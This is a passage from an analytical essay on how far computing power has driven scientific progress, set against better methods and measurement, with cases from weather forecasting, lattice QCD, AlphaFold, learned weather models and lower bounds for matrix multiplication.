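### How much of the gain came from computing?

The share of the variation in forecast quality that computing explains isn't necessarily the share it caused. NOAA's computing grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98 per cent of the variation in it. Anything else that improved steadily over the same years, such as satellites or the equations in the models, would match the forecast record almost as well.

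In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues removed the shared trend by comparing changes between successive observations. The gain from a tenfold increase in computing fell from 242 to 93 Elo points in chess and from 43 to 22 percentage points at BP. The gain for three-day weather forecasts shrank to 0.21°F, and they could no longer distinguish the gain for four to seven days ahead from zero. The Go and protein results held up fairly well, though the protein result rests on only four changes between five systems. They call this a strenuous test because programmers may need time to make full use of a new machine, which seems fair.

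The oil result also comes from only one company. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its figures looked unreliable. The trend can't continue for long, because three rises of 43 percentage points would take the success rate above 100%.

Their case that computing causes the gains rests mainly on the engineers' own experiments. NOAA's staff, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves before they ask for a machine twice as fast. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which would be odd if the machines made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that more computing helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement would have happened without better methods.

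For proteins, one experiment did hold the method fixed. The Rosetta@home project ran the same prediction software with more and more computing. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3 to 8 per cent for each tenfold increase, but the coefficients they print, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.003 to 0.008, or less than one point in 100. When they compared five different systems, the figure was 6.7 points. If the coefficients are right, most of the 6.7 points came from differences between the programs, which included both versions of AlphaFold, a learned model whose method was new.

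The effects of better methods and more computing are hard to separate even in principle, because some methods help only on large machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the measured gain from better methods in language models may result from growing computing power.

Even if computing caused every gain in the table, the scores mostly measure how well programs do a familiar job. The newer *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* looks at research itself. It finds that just under 1 per cent of scientific papers published in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputer, about six times the share in 2015. After adjusting for authors' affiliations and past citations, a paper that used neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5 per cent chance of introducing a term that later papers took up, compared with 16 per cent for a paper that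 used both. Counting such terms is closer to measuring discovery, although a new term can be a new label for an old idea, and stronger research groups may simply adopt both tools sooner.

*Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reviews an analysis of American universities. Computing capacity accounted for 15 to 18 per cent of the variation in research spending and papers, while the pay of support staff accounted for 39 to 44 per cent. Only five universities took part, and successful universities can afford more of both. Still, the analysis suggests that the machines are less useful without people who know how to use them.

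### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is probably the best evidence for the value of large computations, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics. A modern program divides the atmosphere into boxes, estimates the current conditions in each, and applies the laws of motion and heat in small time steps. In 1950 the ENIAC computer needed about a day to produce a simple 24-hour forecast. More than half a century later, a laptop repeated the calculation in about 30 milliseconds.

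By 2015 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was calculating the changes in about 40 billion columns of air twice a day, taking about two and a half hours each time. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Computing power for forecasting had grown about tenfold every five years, so each extra day came with roughly a hundred times more computing. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012), a study of diminishing returns in science, found that the accuracy of one-day forecasts had doubled about every ten years.

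The most obvious use for a bigger computer is to divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much arithmetic. The boxes in ECMWF's weather model were 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. Many clouds are still smaller than that, so programmers approximate their effects with separate rules, and improving those rules also improves the forecast.

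Bauer and colleagues think it is difficult to say how much each kind of improvement contributed, because a better model also makes observations more useful. For example, forecasts for the southern hemisphere were once much worse than those for the northern, but the gap closed after 1999. By then forecasters had learned to combine satellite measurements with the model, using a method that had taken more than ten years to develop. The method needs a lot of computing because it takes about a hundred rounds of model runs to find the starting conditions that best fit the data.

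ECMWF had also produced forecasts for many past years with a single unchanging model, so that only the observations improved. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, used these forecasts to separate the causes of thirty years of progress. They attribute it mainly to the model's finer grid and better physics, and to a large gain from better starting conditions around 2000. New observations contributed less. Their study covers only the satellite era and the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

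A forecast can still fail for lack of measurements, which a faster computer cannot supply. In February 2014 ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong, and researchers traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were very few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and kept that area close to what had actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

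Recent progress has the same mixture of causes. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that an upgrade in November 2024 improved winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11 per cent one day ahead and 2 per cent ten days ahead. They credit new use of weather station readings, better methods for combining observations with the model, and a better description of the land surface. Machine-learning models trained on past weather have extended forecast range much faster than one day per decade. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports a gain of about six hours in a little over a year.

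Larger machines may still help with storm clouds, which a grid of about one kilometre can partly reproduce directly. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes a simulation of the atmosphere, ocean and land together on a 1.25-kilometre grid. On 20,480 processors, it simulated 145.7 days per day of running. At that speed a ten-day forecast would take about an hour and forty minutes, but the fifty slightly different versions that ECMWF runs to judge a forecast's uncertainty would take more than three days.

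Computers made weather forecasts of this kind possible and have made them more accurate ever since. The forecasts save many lives, but they matter less for discovery because they mostly apply physics that Abbe and Bjerknes already knew.

### Merging black holes

Two black holes that orbit each other lose energy by sending out gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, until they merge. Einstein's equations determine what happens, but the usual approximations break down close to the merger. For decades, programs that tried to solve the full equations crashed before the black holes had completed an orbit. In 2005 Frans Pretorius simulated an orbit, the merger and its aftermath, and two other groups soon succeeded with a different method. Computers were already fast enough by then, and the main obstacle had been finding a way to write the equations that kept small errors from growing.

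*The SXS Collaboration's third catalog of binary black hole simulations* (Scheel, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,756 simulated systems. The simulations took about 480 million core-hours, or about 128,000 per system, where a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. The catalogue would not have been feasible with a less efficient method. Scheel and colleagues estimate that their method, which represents space with smooth curves instead of a grid of separate points, is over 1,000 times more efficient than the grid method at comparable accuracy. Some of these calculations now fit on a single computer. One reported in *A catalog of long, eccentric and precessing binary black hole simulations* (2026) ran for 29 days and used 33,000 core-hours.

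Astronomers need these results to interpret the signals from their detectors. A full simulation is too slow to repeat for every combination of masses and spins that might explain a signal, so researchers use the simulations to build and check faster models, some of which interpolate between simulated waves. They look for the masses and spins whose predicted wave best fits the measured one.

The LIGO detectors recorded their first gravitational-wave signal in September 2015. A search for sudden bursts flagged it within minutes, without using simulated waves. Comparing the signal with computed models then made it possible to identify the source as a pair of black holes, about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, that had lost about three solar masses as gravitational waves. The models also made it possible to check that the signal agreed with Einstein's theory.

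In 2007, simulations by several groups also showed that some mergers should throw the resulting black hole out at thousands of kilometres per second, fast enough to escape from any galaxy. Theorists had not expected speeds this high.

More computing would probably help here. Scheel and colleagues say that the next ground-based detectors will need models about ten times more accurate, and space-based detectors may need models more accurate by several further factors of ten. Simulated signals will also have to be longer.

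### The proton and the muon

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons. The forces between them are too strong for the approximations that work for electrons and light, so physicists use lattice calculations. They replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid, have a computer sample many possible arrangements of the quark and gluon fields, and repeat the calculation with finer grids to estimate the result for continuous space. The sign problem that blocks simulations of the Hubbard model doesn't arise in these calculations.

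In 2008 a collaboration centred on Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal, known as BMW, calculated the mass of the proton and several related particles. They used a few measured masses as inputs and ran the calculation on machines that included a Blue Gene computer at Jülich in Germany, capable of roughly 200 trillion operations per second. They got 936 million electronvolts for the proton, give or take about 33 million. Physicists had known the measured value, 938 million, far more precisely for decades. The calculation was an important confirmation that QCD can account for most of the mass of ordinary matter, because the quarks' own masses make up only about 1 per cent of the proton's.

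In the case of the muon, a calculation removed the evidence for a possible discovery. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and each acts as a tiny magnet. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around a muon make this magnet about 0.1% stronger. Physicists can both measure and predict this extra magnetism, so a mismatch could reveal undiscovered particles. For about twenty years, the measured value was higher than the predicted one.

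The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks and gluons. Physicists used to infer it from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. The lattice calculation doesn't need the collision data. BMW's 2021 result, which took hundreds of millions of processor-hours, was higher than the value from collisions, and other groups later agreed with it. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the 2020 estimate from collisions as 6,931 ± 40 and the 2025 lattice estimate as 7,132 ± 61, both in units of a hundred-billionth.

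The lattice value reduced the gap between theory and measurement from about 260 units to about 40, which is within the uncertainty. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, say the lattice work completely eliminated the disagreement. The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), from the experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, also finds measurement and prediction fully compatible.

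However, the lattice value disagrees with most of the collision data, and the most recent collision experiment, CMD-3, disagrees with the earlier ones. Until physicists understand why, they can't be sure that the muon's magnetism fits existing theory. Fermilab measured the magnetism to 127 parts per billion, but the prediction is uncertain by 530 parts per billion. By the marginal test, the prediction is therefore the bottleneck here, and better calculations would help more than a more precise measurement of the muon.

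### The structure of the universe

Astronomers can't experiment on galaxies, so they simulate how matter gathers under gravity and compare the result with the sky. In 1983 Simon White, Carlos Frenk and Marc Davis tested the idea that unseen "dark matter" consists mainly of neutrinos. Neutrinos move so fast that they would have smeared out small clumps of matter in the early universe. In simulations with only tens of thousands of particles, the remaining large clumps were far more strongly clustered than the galaxies in surveys. This helped persuade astronomers to drop the idea and look for a slower particle.

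Later simulations were much larger. The Millennium Simulation of 2005 followed about ten billion particles in a cube more than two billion light-years across, and ran for 28 days on 512 processors. It showed in detail that cold (slow-moving) dark matter can produce a pattern of galaxies like the one we see. This result strengthened a theory that most cosmologists already accepted, and the simulation became a standard tool for predicting what new surveys should find.

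The programs assume that dark matter is a particle that interacts almost only through gravity. Many candidates fit that description, so the simulations can't identify which one is correct. Choosing between them requires a detector, or an observation on a scale where they behave differently.

### Proofs too long to check by hand

Mathematicians were using brute computation to settle questions long before AI systems began finding proofs. The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The question dates from 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time.

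The proof of the four-colour theorem assumes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer checked that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the resulting map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours. People devised this strategy, but no person could have reliably checked all the cases by hand.

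Thomas Hales used a similar division of labour in 1998 to prove that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The journal's referees spent years on the proof and were only 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, in which a computer checked every logical step. One part of that check took about 5,000 processor-hours.

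Computers can also do a much greater share of the work. Suppose we want to colour each whole number red or blue so that no trio like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The search took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a 200-terabyte proof. The result is certain, but nobody can learn from the proof why the limit is 7,825. Whether it counts as a full discovery depends on whether we also want to know the reason.

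### Searching for materials by computer

Researchers come closest to making discoveries by calculation alone in the search for new materials. They calculate the properties of many possible compounds with an approximate method such as density functional theory (DFT), then make only the most promising. In 2006 Jeff Greeley, Jens Nørskov and colleagues screened more than 700 alloys to find a catalyst for producing hydrogen from water. They made one of the best candidates, a combination of bismuth and platinum, and found it worked better than pure platinum, the usual choice.

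Superconductors are an even better example. In 2014 theorists in China calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, at about two million times atmospheric pressure, should lose its electrical resistance at between 191 and 204 degrees above absolute zero, far above the record at the time. Experimenters in Mainz were already compressing hydrogen sulphide because of another calculation, and in 2015 they reported superconductivity at 203 degrees, although at a somewhat lower pressure. The agreement was partly luck, but theorists had identified the substance by calculation before anyone measured it.

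This success doesn't carry over to the cuprates. In the hydrogen compounds, vibrations of the atoms bind the electrons into pairs, as in the 1957 theory of superconductivity, and physicists can calculate that fairly well. The search also depended on Neil Ashcroft's 2004 argument that hydrogen-rich materials were a good place to look.

Screening can also move the bottleneck from computation to synthesis. Microsoft estimated that its researchers could consider perhaps 1,000 candidate materials with supercomputing alone, but by using AI at the start of the search they considered 32.5 million in 80 hours. Chemists can make only a handful of these. Calculating that a compound is stable also doesn't show how to make it, and the conditions it needs to form may be hard to reach.

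### How simulations have led to new laws

None of these calculations revealed a new fundamental law, which is unsurprising because they all start from the known ones. For years, measurements of the muon seemed to show a gap in those laws, but a better calculation removed most of the evidence for it.

Simulations have occasionally revealed higher-level laws. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simplified weather model using slightly rounded numbers, and the new forecast diverged completely from the old one. This became a founding example of chaos theory. In 1975 the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum noticed that many simple equations become chaotic in steps that shrink by the same ratio, about 4.669. Experimenters later found that ratio in heated liquids. In 1993 Matthew Choptuik simulated waves only just strong enough to collapse into a black hole, and found that the black hole's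 mass followed the same simple formula whatever the wave's initial shape. A few years later Julio Navarro, Carlos Frenk and Simon White reported that simulated clumps of dark matter of very different sizes all have nearly the same density profile, though observations of some small galaxies don't fit it well.

Lorenz's computer could do only about 60 multiplications per second, and Feigenbaum used a pocket calculator. In those two cases at least, the scarce resource was a person who would notice an odd result and take it seriously. Scientists may already have found most of the patterns that small machines can reveal, and finding the next ones may require much larger simulations. But in the last two decades they have mostly used large machines for other work, such as interpreting signals from expensive detectors and checking existing theories in physics.

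## Can better ideas replace brute computation?

Protein structure is the best test, because scientists have tried to solve the same problem with both enormous simulations and a cleverer method. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years, so biologists have wanted for about half a century to calculate the shape from that order.

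### Folding a protein step by step

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trial and error. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could sit at only three angles, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A protein that tried ten trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet many proteins fold in thousandths of a second.

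Levinthal concluded from this number that something must guide the chain as it folds, though people sometimes take it as a measure of how hard the problem is for a computer. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed with a simple model that a small energy penalty for wrong angles, a few times the energy of ordinary heat motion, is enough to reduce the folding time to a realistic length.

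In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton gave pessimists further support by proving that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is as hard as any problem in NP, even in a simplified model with two kinds of amino acid on a grid. Like the theorems about electrons, this one concerns the worst case. Evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so real proteins are probably among the easier cases.

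The direct approach is to simulate the protein folding. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Brini, Simmerling and Dill (2020), in *Protein storytelling through physics*, explain that each step has to be about a femtosecond long (a millionth of a billionth of a second), or the simulated atoms stop obeying Newton's laws. A millisecond of folding therefore takes about a trillion steps. The first protein simulation, in 1977, covered about 3 picoseconds (3,000 femtoseconds) and left out the surrounding water. By about 2010 simulations had reached a millisecond, roughly 300 million times longer. If their length had doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did, it would have grown by a factor of only about 90,000.

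Much of that progress came from Anton, a supercomputer that the company D. E. Shaw Research built solely for simulating large biological molecules. Wilson's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* describes its first major results, from 2010. In runs of 100 microseconds, a protein fragment called FiP35 folded and unfolded through the same sequence of steps each time, which surprised some researchers. Another run followed an already folded protein for a millisecond. Anton could simulate a millisecond for tens of thousands of atoms in 100 days, about 100 times faster than other supercomputers. In 2011 the company's researchers folded twelve small proteins, each with 10 to 80 amino acids, and the results closely matched the measured shapes. But a typical human protein has several hundred amino acids and may take far longer to fold. The biophysicist Klaus Schulten told Wilson that only about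 10 per cent of protein-folding problems suited this kind of run.

Folding@home, which Vijay Pande started at Stanford in 2000, runs protein simulations on volunteers' home computers. Each computer runs short simulations, and researchers combine them into a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it moves between them. During the pandemic in 2020, the network passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than any single supercomputer at the time. It simulated about a tenth of a second of motion in total in the coronavirus's proteins.

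### How AlphaFold avoided the simulation

AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the chain folds. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A neural network with about 93 million adjustable numbers uses such patterns to estimate how far apart every two amino acids are. It revises the estimates until they fit together, since if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. A second part of the network turns the estimates into positions for the atoms.

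The main test came in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest targets its median was 87, up from less than 60 for the best team two years earlier. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

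DeepMind trained the final version in about eleven days on 128 cores of its parent company's AI chips. Those cores could have done at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Folding@home, at its 2020 peak, could have done that many in under two hours. The comparison is rough, because AI chips use less precise arithmetic and the total leaves out the designs DeepMind tried and rejected, but it shows that the final calculation was small by the standards of the field. According to *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion article in a scientific journal, such programs now predict a structure in seconds, and a public database holds more than 200 million of their predictions, which few people had thought possible.

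Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, used this result against sceptics in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He recalled critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers", and remarked that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold. He is right about that objection, because the critics had estimated the problem's difficulty from one way of solving it, and a different way needed far less computation. But Yudkowsky was defending a larger claim, that a superintelligence could design working molecular machines with hardly any experiments. That would require predicting how new molecules behave together when they may not resemble anything that evolution has produced, and AlphaFold's success is much weaker evidence that this is possible.

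### What AlphaFold needed first

By the time DeepMind took up protein folding, other people had already collected the data, defined the problem and agreed on how to score an answer. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grew because structural biologists have to deposit their structures when they publish. Bowman (2024), in *AlphaFold and Protein Folding*, puts it at over 200,000 structures, gathered over decades. The archive's staff have estimated that measuring them all again would cost about $20 billion. The field also had CASP, a blind test of structure prediction that John Moult launched in 1994. Brini and colleagues credit blind tests of this kind with reducing bias and speeding up learning across the field.

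However, the data had been available for years, and Bowman says that progress in prediction had hit "somewhat of a plateau". In 2022 Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues retrained an open copy of AlphaFold on 10,000 protein chains, less than 8 per cent of the usual number. Early in training, it was about as accurate as one trained on the full set. The Protein Data Bank had that many structures by about 2000, though a random sample of today's archive is more varied than the whole archive was then. So by the marginal test, the bottleneck in the late 2010s was probably the method. Doubling the number of structures, or the computing for the older programs, would have helped much less than a better method did.

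Those who emphasise physical access can correctly reply that no method would have worked without the archive. But by then, a lack of archived data was no longer what held the field back.

AlphaFold also answers only part of the original question, because it predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Proteins also keep moving after they fold, and the movement often matters for what they do. Bowman points out that AlphaFold gives a single structure even for proteins that switch between several, and often gives the same structure for a normal protein and a mutant. In one study, at least half of 5,000 proteins that seemed to lack a place for a drug to bind turned out to have a hidden pocket that opens when the protein moves. Bowman directs Folding@home, so he has an interest in simulation remaining necessary, but the limitation is real. Folding@home now uses AlphaFold's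 predictions as starting points for simulations of proteins that nobody has measured.

Protein motion is harder to learn than protein shape because no comparable archive of motion exists. Bowman explains that the experimental methods for measuring motion differ too much in resolution to share one format. The archive of shapes can't easily fill the gap, because the number of times biologists have deposited a shape doesn't show how often the protein takes it.

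Researchers have therefore begun to use simulations as training data. Microsoft researchers trained BioEmu (2025) on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion as well as on measurements. It produces thousands of plausible shapes of a protein per hour on one graphics processor. Other successors to AlphaFold model combinations of molecules as well as single proteins. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drugs. Boltz-2 (2025) estimates how tightly a drug binds, about a thousand times faster than the best physical simulations and with nearly the same accuracy. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on drug–protein pairs unlike those in its training data.

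Simulation deserves part of the credit for this success, because the newest models of motion depend on years of brute computation. But the simulations only had to be run once, and the learned model can then make predictions about proteins that nobody has simulated.

### Learning the weather

Weather forecasters have made a similar switch. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, repeating until it reaches ten days. Its programmers gave it no equations of motion and instead trained it on 39 years of past weather, which took about four weeks on 32 chips. It beat ECMWF's most accurate physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast needed less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour on more than 11,000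 processor cores for ECMWF's forecast.

Forecasting centres adopted such models quickly. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. It reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 NOAA introduced a model built from GraphCast. This model uses 0.3 per cent of the computing of NOAA's main physics-based model. Both centres kept their physics-based models in use. NOAA found that its first version was worse at predicting hurricane strength, and that an ensemble combining learned and physical forecasts beat either kind alone.

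The archive behind these models is partly a simulation. GraphCast learned from ERA5, which ECMWF made by running a physics-based model over past decades and continually correcting it with observations. Nobody has measured the wind at every height above the whole Pacific, so the model's equations filled the gaps. The centres also usually start each new forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics-based system helped to produce. Aardvark, a learned system described in 2025, forecasts directly from observations, but it also learned from ERA5. Learned models have therefore removed most of the computation from each forecast, but they still depend on earlier physics-based computation.

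Learned models are also less reliable where the archive has few examples. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every category 3 to 5 hurricane from a learned model's training data and tested it on category 5 storms. It couldn't forecast them properly after training only on weaker ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model did better there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. In another 2025 study, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model still beat leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A physical model has an advantage in such cases because the laws of motion are the same in a record storm as in a mild one.

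### Better algorithms and faster chips

A better algorithm can get the same answer in fewer steps, without the past examples that AlphaFold and GraphCast use to produce approximate answers. Many physical simulations, for example, must calculate the gravity or voltage at every point in space from the surrounding mass or charge. On a cube with 64 points along each edge, a standard method from the 1940s needs around 64⁷ operations. The multigrid method, which solves the problem on a coarse grid first and uses the result to correct finer ones, needs around 64³, or about 17 million times fewer. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, they would take 36 years to match that gain.

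The mathematician Martin Grötschel compared the gains from faster computers and better algorithms on one production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

People probably repeat these examples because they are impressive. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had hardly improved since their invention. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent had improved at least as much as hardware had. Better ideas have therefore matched or beaten faster chips in a large minority of standard calculations, but nobody can count on this for a particular one.

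### How much room is left

Algorithms can also reach a point where they can't be made any faster, and results from 2026 show where that limit lies for two of the most widely used calculations in science. An AI model at OpenAI found these results, so in this case brute computation produced the better ideas. The October results were part of a release of hundreds of mathematical papers, and the model used about three hours of computing per solution on average, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

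The first calculation is matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The school method takes n³ multiplications for grids with n rows. In 1969, Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two grids need eight multiplications, but found a way to use only seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A large grid can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller grids, so the saving repeats at every level. A grid with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, so the count falls from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million).

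| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024 rows |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 282 million |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371 | 14 million, if there were no overhead |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 6 million, if there were no overhead |

OpenAI's October proof showed that the exponent can come as close as one likes to 9/4, or 2.25, without giving an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built one. The basic trick is to encode several multiplications of polynomials so that, when the program adds up the results, most of the terms cancel and leave a row of empty positions. The method uses the empty space to carry an extra product, and so gets c + 2 products from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables gives exponents as close as one likes to

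(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the old record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the bound holds in every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

In November OpenAI proved that no exact method can have a lower exponent. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the argument, which starts from a circuit that sorts a list and checks it for repeats. If matrix multiplication were faster, many such circuits could be combined into one smaller than the smallest circuit that can do the job, which is impossible. The proof checker Lean has verified the exponent. Many researchers had expected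 the exponent to be 2, the lowest conceivable value, since the product of two n × n matrices contains n² numbers.

None of this speeds up matrix multiplication in practice yet. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning its overhead is so large that it would be faster only for matrices far bigger than anyone will ever multiply. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The lower bound leaves some room for practical improvement. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it is only about 3 million multiplications or divisions, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses, and nobody knows how close to that a usable method could come.

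A lower exponent for matrix multiplication would matter a great deal for simulation if the overhead ever came down. The computing time for density functional theory grows with the cube of the system's size, mainly because of operations on large matrices that are in principle no harder than multiplying them. At an exponent of 2.25, a million times more computing would allow a system about 460 times larger, instead of 100 times, but the calculated band gaps would be no more accurate.

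The second calculation is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in instruments from telescopes to medical scanners. Computing it directly takes about n² steps for n samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps. For a million samples, that reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million.

An exact discrete Fourier transform can take slightly fewer than n log n steps. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) refines the figures in Kartal's version of Sussman's method, and its proof has been checked in Lean. The number of steps grows as n times (log n)^0.997, which is less than 1 per cent fewer steps for a million samples, before any overhead. OpenAI's November results went much further. The best possible count for circuits that only add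 and scale numbers is close to n times the square root of log n. Kasanmascheff notes that the same lower limit applies on average to circuits that share work between many signals. For a million samples, the square root reduces the factor of 20 to about 4.5. So even a perfect algorithm would probably gain less than a factor of five, compared with about 50,000 for Cooley and Tukey's.

These limits apply to exact answers for every possible input. Methods that accept a small error, or that use some special feature of the data, can need much less computation.

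### When a shortcut exists

AlphaFold worked because evolution reuses a limited number of folds and because biologists had sequenced and measured so many proteins. It had trouble with unusual folds and with proteins that had little data. In DeepMind's tests, its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Weather models have a similar advantage, because tomorrow's weather usually resembles weather already in the archive.

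Plenty of data isn't enough without such regularity. Wolfram could produce as many examples of his cellular automata as he liked, but his network still failed on the complicated regions, perhaps because they are computationally irreducible or perhaps only because the network was small. With living cells, the problem may instead be too little data. Biologists have good reason to expect regular patterns in them, since cells share most of their machinery, but have measured only a small part of what happens inside.

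Simulation can sometimes supply the missing data. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million density functional theory calculations on molecules, which had taken about six billion hours of processor time. Models trained on them predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, but they reproduce its errors. To avoid this, Microsoft researchers trained a new version of density functional theory on very accurate calculations for small molecules, and it improved the results for larger molecules too. This approach works only where researchers can calculate small cases accurately and those cases resemble the large ones. For the Hubbard model, physicists can't be sure of either, because the competition between stripes and superconductivity changes with the size of the grid.

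Apart from theorems like those on matrix multiplication, researchers have no general way to know in advance that a problem lacks a shortcut. Protein structure prediction was stuck for years, even though the data were in a public archive, until one group found the right way to use them. A long history of failure is therefore only weak evidence that a problem needs brute computation, especially if the data already exist.

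## Do energy, materials and instruments set the limit?

Even AlphaFold depended on an archive of measurements. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that all of natural science depends on measurement, and that the measurements scientists still need keep getting more expensive. If he was right, better simulations and ideas can't keep discovery going for long without a growing supply of energy, materials and instruments.

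### Rescher's argument

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compares research to exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and electric charge. Humans evolved in one small region of this space, their "home base", where their senses work well. Early scientists could study conditions there with little equipment, and in time they found most of what that equipment could reveal. Rescher calls this "discovery saturation".

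Rescher assumes that remote regions of the space of physical conditions hold as many interesting phenomena as nearby ones, so scientists can always find more by going to lower temperatures, higher pressures or more energetic collisions. Each move outwards takes a new generation of instruments, usually about ten times better than the last on some measure. Each generation also costs more, because more remote conditions are harder to produce. Rescher calls this technological escalation and likens it to an arms race against nature.

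Rescher, in *Priceless Knowledge?*, concludes that natural science has no theoretical limit, only an economic one, because the resources needed for each advance grow exponentially. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made a related point about experiments to argue against the hope that superintelligence alone would speed up science.

Researchers move on from their instruments quickly, which is some evidence for Rescher's view. Around 1900 physicists invented the emanation electroscope, which measures how fast a radioactive gas decays. For years only research laboratories seem to have used it. Graduate students were learning on it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949. A cheap version later reached high schools, long after researchers had stopped using theirs.

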